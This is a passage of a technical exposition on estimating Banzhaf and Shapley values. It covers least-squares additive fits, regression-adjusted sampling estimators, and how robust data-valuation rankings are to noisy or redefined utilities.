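The drawback of reusing worths is that the error depends on how much the worths themselves vary. Suppose 100 players each add exactly 1 to every coalition. A single marginal contribution then equals a player's value exactly, but the difference between averages is still typically off by about 0.1 after 10,000 coalitions, because the coalitions differ in how many other players they contain.

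### Values as the best additive fit

One can remove much of this error by fitting a simple game to the sample. Suppose we approximate a game by giving each player i a fixed amount a_i, plus a constant a_0, and choose these numbers to minimize

the sum over all S of [v(S) − a_0 − (the sum of a_i over all i in S)]².

Hammer and Holzman, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), proved that the best a_i are the players' Banzhaf values. In the best fit, the errors average zero over all coalitions, since otherwise changing a_0 would improve the fit. They also average zero over the coalitions that contain i, since otherwise changing a_i would improve it, and therefore over the coalitions without i. So a_i equals the average worth of the coalitions with i minus the average worth of those without i, which is i's Banzhaf value.

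For the joint venture, the constant is −1 and the slopes are 7/4, 5/4 and 3/4. The fitted worth of firms 1 and 2 together matches their actual worth of 2, but the fitted worth of all three firms is 2.75 instead of 4.

The Shapley value comes from a similar fit with no constant, in which the players' amounts must add up to v(N). Each coalition with s members, other than the empty and grand coalitions, has the weight

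1 / C(n − 2, s − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Hammer and Holzman credit this theorem to a 1985 report by Charnes and co-authors, which became Charnes, Golany and colleagues (1988), *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form*. With ten players, a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five.

The weights matter as well as the fixed total. The Shapley weights are all equal with three players, but with four they count pairs half as much as other coalitions. If a fourth firm that contributes nothing joins the joint venture, a fit with a fixed total gives it 0 under the Shapley weights and 1/16 under equal weights.

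Hammer and Holzman saw their theorem as a new justification for the Banzhaf index. It is a good justification if you want a simple summary of all coalitions and have no reason to care more about some than others. The Shapley weights are harder to justify unless you already want the Shapley value.

### Estimating values from a fitted game

The fits also help with estimation, because one can fit a sample of coalitions instead of all of them. If the game is additive, as in the example with 100 players, a small sample is enough to find the values exactly. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) estimate the Banzhaf value from such a sample, pairing each random coalition with the coalition of all the other players. They describe Hammer and Holzman's theorem as limited to simple games, but it covers all games.

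They tested the method on eight games with 8 to 241 players, using 20 worths per player. The players were inputs to a prediction model, and the worth of a set of inputs was the model's average prediction when only those inputs were fixed. The median squared error relative to the true values was 0.2% to 1.7% for simple sampling, 3.7% to 5.5% for the method that reuses every coalition, and at most 0.12% for the sampled fit. Reuse did worse than simple sampling in every game, although Wang and Jia had found it much better in a test with ten players. Which method is better depends on how large the worths are compared with the marginal contributions.

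Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, extended the approach to all averages whose weights depend only on coalition size. They fit a game f whose values are easy to calculate, then use sampling only for what f misses:

φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f).

This method uses the additivity of the values, but the fitted game f need not be additive itself, and decision trees often work well. Fitting f on one part of the sample and estimating the remainder on another keeps the estimate unbiased. With trees, the average error for the Shapley value was up to 3.4 times lower than that of the best earlier method, and for other averages it was up to 390 times lower. But with very small samples, the trees did worse than an older linear method.

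Approximating the Banzhaf value no longer clearly takes fewer worths than approximating other commonly used semivalues. *Adalina* (2026) reports that a 2024 algorithm can approximate all of them with a number of worths that grows only slightly faster than the number of players.

### When the worths are noisy

Much of this work comes from machine learning, where researchers want to know how useful each training example is. The players are the training examples, and a coalition's worth is the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in it. People use the values to find mislabelled examples or to decide how much to pay those who supply data. Training usually involves random choices, so the same examples can give a different accuracy each time.

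Some models avoid this problem. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an item from the most similar training examples. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for $k$-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) calculates exact Banzhaf values for this classifier in time that grows with the square of the number of examples. The noise can be severe for neural networks. When Wang and Jia valued a set of images in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training, the average correlation between the runs' rankings was 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.86 for the Banzhaf value.

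They explain this with a measure called the safety margin:

1. Take two players i and j such that, for coalitions of every size, adding i instead of j raises the worth by at least τ on average.
2. Add an error to each of the 2^n worths, and measure the noise by the square root of the sum of the squared errors.
3. The safety margin is the smallest amount of noise that can stop the rule from ranking i above j, in the least favourable game and for the least favourable pair.

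Their theorem is that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. The table compares margins with that of paying players what they add to the grand coalition:

| Players | Contribution to the grand coalition | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

The difference between two players' values is a weighted sum of differences in worth, so noise distorts it most when it falls on the coalitions with the largest weights. With equal weights, an error of a given size has the same effect whichever coalition it falls on. The Shapley value gives large weights to the few very small and very large coalitions, so a few errors there can change the difference substantially.

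If each worth has an independent error of typical size σ, the total noise is about σ × 2^(n/2), which grows as fast as the Banzhaf margin, so the exponential growth in the table is less impressive than it looks. But independent errors mostly cancel out, unlike those in the theorem's worst case. With 20 players and every worth measured once, the typical error in the difference between two players' values is about 0.003σ for the Banzhaf value and 0.11σ for the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value therefore does have an advantage under this kind of noise, although with many players nobody can measure every worth, and sampling adds its own error.

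Wang and Jia acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee may be too cautious when the source of the noise is known. The measure also covers only pairs in which one player is better at every coalition size. If i is more useful in small coalitions and j in large ones, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank them differently even without noise, and we can't tell from stability which ranking is right. The theorem also doesn't cover the sizes of payments, which matter if the values are used to divide money.

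The result also depends on the kind of noise. Li and Yu studied noise made up of one random factor per player, whose variance depends on whether the player is in the coalition. Using a different measure of robustness, they proved that the best semivalue is a weighted Banzhaf value. If the factors for present and absent players are uncorrelated, each player should join with probability

(variance when absent) / (variance when absent + variance when present).

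If the noise variance for a player's absence is three times that for its presence, small coalitions have the least reliable worths, and the best probability of including each other player is 3/4. The ordinary Banzhaf value is best only if the two variances are equal. In experiments on real data, no single value was best in every case.

A stable ranking is also not always more useful. When Wang and Jia tested how well the values identified mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight of 13 data sets, worse on four and equally well on one.

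Changing the definition of worth can matter as much as noise. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) valued the same examples by accuracy and by the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. On one credit data set, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.47 for the Shapley value and 0.87 for the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf rankings agreed more closely than the Shapley rankings on seven of eight data sets, but on the eighth their correlation was 0.40, against 0.67 for the Shapley value.
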